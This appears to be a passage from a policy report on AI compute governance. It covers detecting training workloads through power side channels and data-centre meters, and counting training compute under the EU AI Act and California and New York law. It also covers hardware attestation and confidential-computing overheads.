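On a bare-metal server, the provider may be unable to collect the nine readings because the customer controls the software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested a method that doesn't need that software. They clamped a probe around the cables that power a single NVIDIA H200 and measured changes in the current 10 million times a second.

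The study used 930 five-second recordings: 510 of training, 170 of inference and 250 of non-AI work. The training and inference recordings covered 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. The others covered 25 kinds of work, counting an idle chip as one kind. The study's classifier sorted the recordings into the three categories with 97 percent accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data.

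The optimizer update was the clearest sign of training. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure every training recording included at least one complete update. A real job with longer steps might not complete an update within a five-second recording, so a working monitor would probably need to record for longer. A slower instrument might be enough, because keeping one in 256 measurements hardly affected the results.

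These are real measurements, but they all come from one chip. They don't show whether the classifier would work on a different model, or what a probe would record when thousands of chips exchange data. Someone would also have to install a probe on every monitored chip and protect it from interference. That might be practical for inspecting a few machines but would be a large project for a whole cloud.

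Fast recordings also raise a privacy problem. Other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover details of a neural network's design, which a customer may regard as a trade secret. A provider could reduce the risk by keeping the classifier's output and deleting the recording, unless it needs the recording to resolve a dispute.

### Measuring power for a whole data centre

One meter on a building's power supply would be much easier to install than thousands of probes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied this approach using simulated data in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. They looked for the cycle of computing and communicating that repeats about once a second in large training jobs.

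Steps in real training jobs vary in length, because each one waits for the slowest chip. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used an algorithm that follows a frequency as it drifts, a technique from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. In five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96 percent of the simulated training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. A simpler method that looked for a fixed frequency detected 98 percent of runs with a steady cycle, but only 23 percent when the cycle drifted moderately.

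The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that controls power at a large AI data centre and records it once a second, so even a well-monitored site might need a faster meter.

The 96 percent figure depends on how closely the simulation matches a real data centre. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) supplied the training component, a model based on published measurements in which computing takes up 55 to 80 percent of each cycle. Kimpson and colleagues designed the inference component themselves and have not checked it against recordings from a real service. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, the false-alarm rate could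 be well above 1 percent. In April 2026, Ansari noted that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. The simulation gives a first estimate for a whole data centre, but regulators still lack a measured false-alarm rate.

Even a true 1 percent rate would mean about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 five-minute recordings. A test that combined each day's recordings raised only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

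The method detects a regular cycle, but training isn't always the cause. Kimpson and colleagues warn that batches of inference, a scientific program with a similar cycle or the chips' own power controls could trigger a false detection. In their simulation, the main job took 90 percent of the power used for AI. A cloud data centre with many customers may have no dominant job, and a meter for the whole building can't show whose job caused the pattern. The approach therefore suits a site with one operator better than a shared cloud.

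Training doesn't always show up as swings in a data centre's power use. Sudden swings can damage equipment and destabilise the electricity grid, so operators have good reason to smooth them. On the 100-megawatt cluster, smoothing completely removed the swings from training. A steady power reading is therefore not evidence that a data centre isn't training a model.

Researchers also disagree about what the pattern looks like. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, simulated three data centres to help grid operators spot loads that rise and fall together. They assume that power jumps when chips communicate, whereas *EasyRider* describes a drop, as do Ko and Zhu. Recordings from working data centres, matched with logs of what the chips were doing, could settle the question, but companies treat such measurements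 as proprietary.

### Whether a classifier works on another chip

Clouds regularly add new chips, and retraining the classifier for each one would take time. Rahman and Tajdari tested whether retraining is necessary by leaving out each of their nine GPU models in turn, training the classifier on the other eight and testing it on the missing one. The classifier was 100 percent accurate on eight of the nine models and above 99 percent accurate on the B200.

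Those scores are higher than the 98.2 percent for all the GPUs together, which is odd for a harder test. This is probably because many of the same programs ran on several GPUs, so the classifier had already been trained on much of the work it was tested on, even though the chip was new. A tougher test would leave both the chip and the programs out of the training data.

Classifiers trained on data from only one GPU gave less consistent results. Accuracy stayed above 90 percent when they were trained on one data-centre GPU and tested on another. Those trained on a consumer card often scored below 50 percent on data-centre GPUs, which is worse than chance. A regulator therefore shouldn't accept results from consumer cards as evidence that a classifier will work in a cloud.

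All nine models came from NVIDIA. There appears to be no published test of training detection on AMD GPUs, Google TPUs, Amazon Trainium or Huawei Ascend chips. The closest work is *Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which groups 18 programs by their behaviour to help data centres manage power. It uses power readings from AMD's MI300X and utilisation readings from NVIDIA's A100.

The groups in *Minos* didn't match the programs' purposes. On the AMD chip, training a Llama 2 model fell into the same power group as some inference with that model. Another group combined image generation and chatbot inference with physics simulations. Jain and colleagues weren't trying to detect training, and they grouped the programs only by how power compared with the chip's rated limit, so a purpose-built classifier might do better. But their results show that a power profile alone can be a poor guide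 to what a job is for.

The manufacturers' tools also measure utilisation differently, as the previous section explained, so Jain and colleagues didn't compare it directly between the two makes. They found that AMD's standard power reading was an average over several milliseconds. That hardly matters for a classifier that takes one reading a second, but it would hide the fast changes that Gargiulo and Kulp studied. AMD's MI300A reports the combined power draw of its processor, GPU and memory, according to *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026). A classifier trained on NVIDIA's GPU readings would misinterpret that figure unless someone adjusted it.

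A regulator could commission the missing test, which would run the same training, inference and non-AI programs on every major chip, and publish the error rates for each. Without it, customers using one manufacturer's chips might be wrongly flagged far more often than customers using another's, even under the same rule. Until the results are published, a cloud that rents out other makes of chip should rely mainly on the job's size and duration and on what the customer has declared.

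### Checking a customer's declaration

Heim and colleagues propose that providers ask customers what they plan to run and then use telemetry to check the answer. The provider would first list the hardware set-ups it rents out that are large enough for frontier training, of which there may be only a few. For each one, it would develop and test a classifier using telemetry from known jobs. A customer that wanted one of these set-ups would prove its identity and declare the intended use. The provider would then compare the declaration with the classifier's result and look more closely at uncertain cases.

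The full process is still a proposal, and the compute laws described earlier don't require it. The provider could respond to each combination of declaration and telemetry as follows.

| Customer declares | Readings resemble | Provider's response |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Training | Add the job to the named model's total |
| Inference | Inference | Keep the record and check a sample |
| Inference | Training | Ask for an explanation and evidence |
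| Training | Inference | Keep counting the job as training and ask whether the plan has changed |

Declarations leave the provider far fewer training jobs to find by itself, but they also make each remaining flag less reliable. Suppose 95 of the 100 training jobs in the earlier example are declared. The classifier then has to find the other five among 9,905 jobs. It would probably find all five, along with the same 303 false flags, so fewer than 2 percent of its flags would be correct. If the provider looks only at the 200 largest jobs, there would be about eight flags, five of them correct, and a small team could investigate all eight properly.

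Heim and colleagues compare this follow-up to a bank asking a client about a suspicious payment. The cloud customer could explain that it was running a physics simulation, or show that it had declared the wrong type of job. They suggest that spot checks may be enough for less risky customers, with continuous monitoring for riskier ones. Providers would also need to explain in their terms of service which readings they collect and how they use them.

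A declaration is also useful when both sides agree that a job is training. Ten models trained with 2 × 10^24 operations each use as much compute in total as one model trained with 2 × 10^25, but only the single larger model would exceed the EU's higher threshold. The classifiers described here only sort jobs into broad types, so they can't distinguish these cases. The declaration should name the model that each job belongs to and give the total operations expected for training that model. To check this, the provider or an auditor would need evidence from the developer, such as training logs that show which jobs continued from the same saved model.

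## Training that does not happen in one run

The rule in the second section depends on one figure, the compute used to train a model so far. That figure is simple to define if one developer trains one model in one continuous job on one cluster. But a developer may start from another company's model, train it further on a second cluster, restart the training dozens of times, and then use the resulting model to generate training text for a smaller one. A scheduler gives each step its own job number and doesn't need to link them.

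Connecting the jobs that contributed to a model requires a record of the model's lineage, meaning the runs, models and generated data that went into it. Given this record and the legal rules for which jobs count, a program can add up their compute.

### What each law counts

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both count compute from the original training run and from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the California Department of Technology invited public comments on California's definition until June 2026, ahead of the recommendations due in January.

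The EU counts compute from a wider range of activities. The AI Act's preamble covers activities meant to improve a model before deployment, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines tell developers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with listed exceptions. Amendments to the Act took effect in July 2026, but they didn't suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

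| Activity | EU total for the 10^25 threshold | California and New York total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Included | Included |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Included, even for discarded data | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Training a larger model whose outputs teach this one | Excluded | Not mentioned |
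| Training a separate model to score this one's answers | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests and exploratory research | Excluded | Not mentioned |

The state laws, in the copies from AGORA and the New York State Senate, list what the total "shall include", but the list may not be exhaustive. A regulator could argue that generating training text is part of the original training run, and a developer could dispute that.

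The EU also has a narrower total, for models below the systemic-risk level, that counts only compute directly contributing to updates of the model's parameters. One model can therefore have two EU totals and a different one in California. The record should list each activity separately so that the software for each law can add up the entries that count under that law.

### Fine-tuning another company's model

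When a company fine-tunes an openly available model on rented chips, the cloud provider's records show a customer running a modest job. The order doesn't show that the original model had already taken, say, 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The record needs to include the base model's identifier, developer and total training compute.

The EU's one-third test, described in the first section, depends on that total. For this base model, a third is 10^25 FLOP, so a company that spends 5 × 10^24 on its modification normally wouldn't take on a provider's duties. If the company can't find out or estimate the original total, the Commission instead uses a third of the legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a base model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. The same modification would exceed either limit. Developers can spare smaller companies this problem by publishing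 their compute totals.

A company that exceeds the limit when modifying a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission, which presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities. The company's technical documentation, copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the modification. The Commission expects few companies to reach the limit at present. The guidelines don't explain how to treat a series of small updates, so the record should include a running total for each company that modifies a model.

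The test doesn't apply to the original developer. The Commission treats everything that developer does after the start of the main pre-training run, including updates after release, as work on the same model. A model released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore pass 10^25 a year later, so the developer has to keep recording its training compute after release.

Fine-tuning through a developer's online service is harder to attribute to one party. The customer supplies the data and the developer supplies the chips, so the cloud's records show only the developer. The Commission says control over the model's weights, its trained parameters, may be an important factor in deciding who modified it. A field showing who holds the weights would let a reviewer consider that factor.

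SB 1047, a California bill that the Governor vetoed in 2024, had a fixed limit instead. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it would have covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations. That is close to the EU's one-third for a base model trained with 10^26 operations. For a base model trained with 6 × 10^26, the EU limit would be 2 × 10^26, but SB 1047's would still have been 3 × 10^25. A fixed limit is easier to code because it doesn't require the base model's total, but as base models grow, it covers changes that are smaller relative to the original training.

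SB 53 has no separate limit for fine-tuning. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to train a frontier model. This suggests that lightly fine-tuning another company's frontier model doesn't make someone a frontier developer, but the compute total includes "the original training run" and the law doesn't specify whose. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advises companies that modify frontier models to check whether they are covered. A coded rule should send these cases to a lawyer.

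### Reinforcement learning on separate machines

When developers train a language model with reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem, and a program or another model scores them. Training then makes the better attempts more likely. Making the attempts is inference, so a developer may run them on other machines, possibly the same ones that serve its customers. The scheduler would then record a training job in one place and an inference service in another. A compute total based only on the training job would leave out the attempts.

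The omitted compute can be a large share of the total. A model performs about two operations per parameter to generate a token and six to train on it. Generation therefore accounts for a quarter of the compute if the developer trains once on every attempt, and 57 percent if it trains on only one in four.

AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, was far more extreme. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and 10^11 to train on it, a ratio of 540 to one. Erben and colleagues would count both, because they include computation that either updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Generating AlphaGo Zero's moves meets the second criterion because the moves reflected what the program had learned so far and would have been much less useful for training a different model.

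The Commission's rule on private synthetic data leads to the same answer and also covers discarded attempts. California's phrase "reinforcement learning" doesn't distinguish attempts from updates, but the natural reading includes both.

So that the compute used to generate training data can be counted, the inference service should log how many tokens it generates for training and which model they will train. This separates them from tokens generated for customers. The log should also record the inference machines' own utilisation. Memory speed often limits text generation, so applying the training cluster's 40 percent utilisation could greatly overstate the number of operations.

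### How much compute comes after pre-training

Leading developers rarely publish how much compute they use after pre-training. Erben and colleagues estimated that one round of fine-tuning for Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1 percent of its pre-training compute. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, they cite an estimate that about 20 percent of total training compute was used after pre-training. They say they probably wouldn't have predicted such a shift a year earlier.

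Both figures are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The Llama estimate relies on a guessed batch size, and the DeepSeek figure covers one model. Erben and colleagues also found that DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models that had shared detailed information about its training.

The share of compute used after pre-training affects when a model reaches a threshold. If that share is 20 percent, the model reaches 10^25 FLOP with only 8 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training. If it is half, 5 × 10^24 is enough. A developer that forecasts only pre-training compute could therefore miss a notice that is already due.

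Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of minor activities if these add up to less than 20 percent of the total. This would save developers work on models far from a threshold, but it could hide the fact that a model has crossed one. If a model's true total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold of 10^25, and 18 percent goes untracked, the recorded total is only about 9 × 10^24. The exemption would be safe for the EU threshold if the tracked total were below 8 × 10^24, because the true total would then be below 10^25.

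Compute is also a poor guide to how much a late stage changes a model, so even a perfect compute record can't replace testing after a small update. One round of preference training for Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the original training. It raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

### Synthetic data and distillation

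Synthetic data is training material produced by a model. The cloud's records may show its generation only as an inference job that ended months before training began, perhaps under another account. If the data stays private, the Commission counts the forward passes that produced it toward training compute. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count all 100. Public synthetic data is exempt because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data.

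Erben and colleagues would exclude any synthetic data that could be reused to train other models. They compare it to human-written text, and note that an auditor would struggle to tell which model wrote it. They also don't want the rule to favour companies that buy such data over those that generate their own. But they acknowledge that the AI Act's preamble names synthetic data generation.

The practical objection is serious because a company that buys data can't inspect the seller's chips. A label on each dataset would help by showing which model generated it, how many tokens were generated and kept, how much compute was used and whether the data are public. Without the seller's cooperation, the buyer could only make a rough estimate.

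The label also prevents overcounting when one dataset is used to train several models. If a dataset took 10^24 FLOP to generate and was used to train three models, each model's EU total should include the full 10^24. Adding the three totals would count that work three times, so a regulator can't use the sum to check how much computing the company did.

Distillation trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher, but its exception doesn't mention the compute used to generate those outputs. If the outputs stay private, the general rule appears to include that compute. The record therefore has to separate the compute used to train the teacher from the compute used to run it.

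The first version of New York's RAISE Act treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too, according to Cooley. The New York State Senate's text of the original bill defined distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. The March 2026 amendments removed the distillation provision. The provision addressed a weakness of compute thresholds, because a distilled model can gain abilities that its own training compute doesn't reflect. But it would have been hard to automate, since someone has to judge whether two models have "similar" capabilities.

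### A family of models with two legal totals

Suppose a developer builds a large model with 400 billion parameters and a small one with 40 billion, both dense. The work has five stages:

1. An older model with 200 billion parameters writes 10 trillion tokens of private text, and the best of it goes into the large model's training data.
2. The large model pre-trains on 30 trillion tokens.
3. During reinforcement learning, it generates 24 trillion tokens of attempts and trains on six trillion of them.
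4. The finished large model writes 10 trillion tokens of private text for the small model, and the developer keeps half.
5. The small model trains from scratch on those five trillion tokens and 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text.

The table uses two operations per parameter for each generated token and six for each training token. The last column includes only activities named in the state laws.

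| Activity | EU total (10^25 FLOP) | California and New York total (10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing text for the large model | 0.40 | Not named |
| Pre-training the large model | 7.20 | 7.20 |
| Generating attempts | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| Training on attempts | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| **Large model** | **10.96** | **10.56** |
| Writing text for the small model | 0.80 | Not named |
| Training the small model | 0.48 | 0.48 |
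| **Small model** | **1.28** | **0.48** |

The large model exceeds the EU's 10^25 threshold early in pre-training. It exceeds the states' 10^26 threshold only because the total includes the reinforcement learning attempts. Without them, the total would be 8.64 × 10^25. If the developer planned the reinforcement learning from the start, California's definition covers the developer as soon as training begins, because it includes developers who intend to use enough compute.

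The small model exceeds the EU threshold because of the text that the large model generated for it. Counting only the half of that text that the developer kept would reduce the total to 8.8 × 10^24, below the threshold. With a 30 percent margin of error, the full total is too close to the threshold for the code in the second section to classify, so a person would review it. The small model is far below the threshold in the state laws even if the generated text counts.

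If the developer had instead made the small model by cutting down the large one and training it further, the large model's compute would appear to count toward the small model's total. The Commission includes the compute behind any existing weights that a developer builds into a new model. The total would then be about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly ten times as much. The lineage should therefore record, for each link, whether the new model received weights or only data from the earlier one.

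In the example, the small model counts as separate because it has its own pre-training run. The Commission doesn't define precisely when a model counts as separate, and it names distillation as one of the techniques that make this unclear.

### Merged models with a shared base

Developers sometimes average the weights of several models to combine their strengths. Suppose a base model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and the developer trained two specialised versions of it with another 10^24 each, then merged them. The correct total for the merged model is 8 × 10^24. Adding the two versions' totals of 7 × 10^24 would count the base twice and give 1.4 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold.

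Erben and colleagues recommend counting the compute for a shared base model only once. Software can do this if every run has a permanent identifier and every model lists the runs that produced it. The program traces a model's lineage and adds each run's compute the first time that run appears.

Experts disagree about how to count the training compute of models assembled from separately trained parts. Erben and colleagues consider a developer who combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture of experts. They would count only the largest single total, 10^25, because combining existing abilities doesn't necessarily create new ones. The Commission's rule on existing weights appears to require adding all ten totals, giving 10^26. The Commission's approach is easier to apply consistently, but it may overstate what the combined model can do.

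### Restarts and interruptible machines

During a long run, developers regularly save the model's state in a file called a checkpoint. If a machine fails, they load the latest checkpoint and repeat the work done since. The scheduler usually records the restart as a new job. A rule that treats each job as a separate model would divide a run with 40 restarts into 41 compute totals, possibly all below the threshold.

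Adding every job together causes a smaller error in the other direction, because it counts repeated work. If a 30-day run restarts 40 times and loses an hour and a half of work each time, it repeats 60 hours, about 8 percent of the total. The lost work didn't contribute to the final model, so the Commission's general rule seems to exclude it, although the guidelines don't mention restarts. Each job should record which checkpoint it loaded and the training steps at which it started and stopped. If one job ends at step 10,500 and the next starts from step 10,000, the software can detect the 500 repeated steps.

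Interruptible machines also create gaps in the record. Cloud providers rent out spare capacity cheaply but can take it back at short notice, and some training software can continue on the machines that remain. If a run uses 64 machines for ten days and 40 for the next 20, the correct total is 1,440 machine-days. Multiplying the original 64 by 30 days gives 1,920, a third too many. The record needs to include the start and stop time of every machine, linked to one run identifier.

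### Mixed chips and several sites

A developer may train on new chips and use older ones for reinforcement learning attempts or extra capacity. The Commission allows developers to average the chips' peak speeds, weighted by the number of each type. This works when all the chips run for the same length of time, but the average can be wrong when they don't.

Suppose 1,000 H100s run for 60 days and 3,000 older A100s run for the first 20. The Commission's examples use peaks of 989 TFLOP/s for the H100 and 300 for the A100, so the average for the 4,000 chips is about 472. If both types have the same utilisation, applying that average to all 120,000 chip-days understates the total compute by 27 percent. Calculating each period separately, as in the guidelines, avoids the error. The record should list chip-hours and utilisation for each type of chip, because neither can be recovered from a single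 average.

Splitting training across several sites can make it easier to get enough power. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports predictions that the largest training runs will need data centres drawing five gigawatts by 2030, and that much power is hard to find in one place. But chips normally exchange updates several times a second, and longer distances add delays. A training method called DiLoCo reduces this traffic by letting parts of the system work independently for longer before combining updates. Developers have used it to train a model with 10 billion parameters, which is much smaller than frontier models.

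Companies can also install faster links. Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model across more than one data centre. Transformer quotes Dylan Patel, founder of the research company SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft had signed fibre contracts worth over $10 billion to connect its data centres. It is unclear how much efficiency developers lose by spreading out pre-training. Reinforcement learning needs fewer exchanges between chips, so it may be easier to distribute.

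When a training run is split across sites, each site's scheduler records only its own part. The developer would underreport compute if it used one site's figures for the whole model, and overreport it if every site submitted the run's total. Sharing a run identifier and having each site report only its own operations avoids both errors. This also works when the sites belong to different providers, but someone then has to combine their records.

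Some rules apply to clusters instead of models. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* shows that the vetoed bill defined a cluster by much the same capacity and networking speed as Executive Order 14110 did. As training across sites improves, the size of any single cluster becomes a less reliable guide to how large a model its owner can train. Ownership may remain a better guide. Compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that fears of governments losing track of who has enough compute for frontier models are overstated. The article cites research suggesting that only around a dozen companies own data centres that could supply that much compute, even when it is spread across several locations.

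## Evidence signed by the hardware

The lineage records in the previous section come from schedulers, logs and forms, all of which the developer or the cloud provider can edit. An outsider who trusts neither company needs evidence that is harder to forge. Many processors can already provide this through attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement about its identity and the software loaded on it. Attestation usually comes with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area whose code and data the machine's operator can't read or alter. The industry sells the combination as "confidential computing", mainly to customers who want to keep data and models secret from their cloud provider.

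### How a chip signs a report

RATS, the internet standard for remote attestation, defines a common set of terms. The attester is the machine that makes claims about itself, and its signed claims are the evidence. A verifier compares the evidence with reference values, which describe a machine in its proper state. The relying party is whoever acts on the result, such as a regulator. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to AI hardware and notes that the order of the messages between the parties can vary.

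NVIDIA keeps much of its design secret, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how the H100 does it from patents, open-source drivers and experiments:

1. At the factory, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for it.
2. When the chip starts, it runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. It combines its secret with measurements of that firmware to create a second key, the attestation key. A measurement here is a short digital fingerprint that changes if the software changes.
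3. The verifier sends the chip a random number, which the chip must include in its answer. This prevents anyone from reusing an old report.
4. The chip returns a report with 64 measurement records covering its firmware and settings, signed with the attestation key.
5. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root certificate, and asks an NVIDIA service whether any of them has been revoked.
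6. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference values for that version of the firmware and driver. A single mismatch means that the chip isn't in the expected state.
7. The relying party acts on the result, for example by sending confidential data to the machine.

The GPU's report covers only the GPU. Confidential mode also needs a CPU with its own TEE, either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). The CPU protects a "confidential virtual machine" and signs a second report about the software the virtual machine started with, and a complete check needs both reports.

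### What attestation proves about a training run

In the earlier two-provider example, Provider A rented out 4,000 H100s for 45 days. A valid report from each chip would show that all 4,000 were genuine H100s, and because every chip has its own key, the provider couldn't list one chip twice. Fresh daily reports would show that the chips stayed in service.

But the reports wouldn't show how many operations the chips performed, which could be anything from zero to the ceiling of 1.54 × 10^25. They also wouldn't show whether the chips were training or answering requests, or which model they were working on. And a company chooses which chips to present, so a regulator needs another source for how many the company owns.

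Attestation also mainly covers what is loaded at launch, while training programs and data usually arrive later. Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are trying to fill this gap, according to *Part II* of a report on hardware guarantees (Petrie and Aarne, 2025). In EQTY Lab's approach, hardware keys sign a record of the software loaded at the start, and a temporary key signs any code or data loaded afterwards. An auditor with detailed logs can then check them against the signatures. Schambach and colleagues add a module to the operating system that fingerprints the AI program. A separate service releases the program's decryption keys only if the fingerprint matches the customer's policy. A similar system could enforce a compute rule by releasing a saved model only to a machine that runs an approved counting program, though that use is hypothetical.

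All of this depends on the hardware's resistance to tampering, which has limits. Researchers regularly find flaws in processor TEEs, and NVIDIA's confidential mode isn't designed to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Gu and colleagues also found weaknesses in how the H100 protects some control information and reported them to NVIDIA.

Ansari argues that security for governance can be imperfect as long as cheating costs more than complying or, for a government with specialised laboratories, leaves traces that an inspector can find. By that standard, signed firmware and the other protections on today's best chips could be enough to enforce domestic rules on ordinary companies. Checking another government's chips would require much stronger hardware.

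### An attested policy engine

A cloud provider that runs the policy engine applying a compute rule can also change that engine. The most practical use of attestation today may be to assure outsiders that it hasn't, which doesn't require AI chips. The provider could run the engine in a confidential virtual machine on an ordinary Intel or AMD processor. The regulator would publish the program and the coded rule, an auditor would calculate the expected fingerprint, and the machine would attach a signed report to each day's decisions.

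If the rule was part of the measured software and someone changed the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, the fingerprint would no longer match. The engine does so little arithmetic that a slowdown wouldn't matter. Clouds already offer the necessary machines, so this needs integration work but no new hardware. The auditor would still have to check the compute totals separately.

### Differences between manufacturers

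| Hardware | Does it attest? | Whose certificates the check depends on | Can one protected machine cover many accelerators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell GPUs | Yes | NVIDIA's | Yes, up to eight in one server |
| Intel processors with TDX | Yes, for a virtual machine | Intel's | Only if the accelerators support it |
| AMD processors with SEV-SNP | Yes, for a virtual machine | AMD's | Only if the accelerators support it |
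| AMD Instinct GPUs | Unconfirmed | AMD's | Unconfirmed |
| AWS Nitro | Isolates virtual machines; not an accelerator | AWS's | Unconfirmed |
| Google TPU | Unconfirmed | Google's | Unconfirmed |
| Amazon Trainium | Unconfirmed | Amazon's | Unconfirmed |
| Huawei Ascend | Unconfirmed | Huawei's | Unconfirmed |

A regulator should treat "unconfirmed" as "no" until the manufacturer documents a report that outsiders can check. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Trusting What You Cannot See* that processors with TEEs are widely available but that support on accelerators "remains inconsistent". According to Petrie and Aarne, AWS's Nitro system uses special network cards to keep virtual machines apart, which protects customers from each other but doesn't make a Trainium chip sign anything.

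A company other than the manufacturer can check a chip's reports. Intel, for example, runs a service that checks reports from one or more NVIDIA H100 or B200 GPUs. The check is only partly independent, because verifying an H100 report still requires NVIDIA's certificates and reference values. Independence is harder to achieve for TPUs and Trainium, because any certificate would come from Google or Amazon, the companies under scrutiny. Governments that distrust each other face a similar problem, because checking an Ascend chip would depend on Huawei's keys, just as checking an H100 depends on NVIDIA's.

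A policy that covers all these chips shouldn't depend on each manufacturer's report format. The verifier could translate every report into one short result with the chip's model and identifier, the time of the check, and "passed", "failed" or "not available". The policy engine needs "not available", just as it needs a third answer on compute, so that a developer doesn't fail a check because its chips can't attest. The regulator may still want other evidence from that developer, such as an inspection.

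### From one chip to a cluster

Release notes from NVIDIA (2025) list a confidential computing mode that places eight Hopper GPUs and the four switches between them in one confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA says this mode leaves traffic between the GPUs unencrypted for speed, and that attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs. In April 2026 Ansari, citing an earlier paper on hardware guarantees, wrote that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support jobs on more than one GPU, but this was already out of date for a single server.

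The same release notes list only single-GPU protection for the newer B200. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) has since reported training and inference across eight B200s with encrypted traffic between them. NVIDIA's *Attestation Examples* includes a procedure for attesting several Blackwell GPUs. NVIDIA describes its next-generation rack, with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 CPUs, as a single protected domain.

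Ansari's wider objection still holds, because frontier training uses thousands of chips. Provider A's 4,000 H100s would fill 500 servers, each with its own signed report. A verifier could check all 500, but valid reports don't prove that the servers worked on the same model. The record would still need the run identifier described in the previous section, and some way to tie that identifier to each report.

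Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode blocks the direct route from a GPU to the network, so data has to take a slower path through the server's main processor. Because chips in a large training run exchange data constantly, protecting a whole cluster of this generation of GPUs could slow work considerably more than protecting one server would. Asad and Grunseid did not measure transfers between servers or attestation.

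### What confidential mode costs

Asad and Grunseid, who work at a company called Confidential.ai, ran each job twice on the same machine, with confidential mode on and off.

| Job on B200 GPUs | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Training a 41-billion-parameter dense model in BF16, eight GPUs | 13% more time |
| Training the same model in FP8, eight GPUs | 24% more time |
| Training a mixture of experts with about 43 billion parameters, eight GPUs | 11% more time |
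| Inference with well-configured software, four GPUs | About 1.5% lower output |
| Inference with well-configured software, eight GPUs | About 3% lower output |
| Inference with standard software, one GPU | 34–39% lower output |

The arithmetic hardly slows down, but moving commands or data on or off a chip takes longer because the hardware has to encrypt them. Sending one command to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45, and encryption slowed data transfers between GPUs by 10 to 18 percent. Tuned inference slows down so little because better software can bundle commands. Training has to move data between GPUs at every step, so Asad and Grunseid regard its overhead as a limit of the hardware.

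Other inference tests fit this explanation. NVIDIA found minimal overhead on its B300 with optimised software, whereas Schambach and colleagues measured 35 to 63 percent on a single H200. The chips and models differed too, so software may not account for the whole gap.

With a 13 percent overhead, a 45-day training run would take about 51 days. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers might accept a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent in typical cases, 5 percent if regulations required it and 20 percent with strong political backing. Developers would therefore resist a law that made them train in confidential mode at current overheads.

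The slowdown also affects compute accounting. Each GPU training the dense model in BF16 performed 550 trillion operations per second in confidential mode and 627 trillion without it. A provider that used the normal utilisation figure to estimate the compute of a job run in confidential mode would overstate it by 14 percent.

### Why confidential mode hides the meter

Confidential mode also removes the best source of data for compute accounting. NVIDIA states that on the H100 this mode disables all performance counters, because detailed readings could leak information about protected work. NVIDIA's measure of utilisation, described earlier, needs one of those counters to show how busy the Tensor Cores are. A job therefore cannot have both a hardware reading of how much it computed and signed evidence of its hardware and software.

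A developer mode supports performance measurements, and the attestation report shows when it is on. The mode is meant for debugging, so it would be a poor basis for a permanent meter. With the B200 in confidential mode, Asad and Grunseid could not profile individual GPU programs, but they could still record power draw and overall utilisation, which give rougher estimates of the number of operations.

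Some arrangements let the cloud provider see even less. In NVIDIA's "confidential bare metal", the AI company operates and verifies the machines itself, and the infrastructure provider stays outside the protected boundary. A law that relies on cloud providers to check their customers would have to specify what happens when a customer chooses this option.

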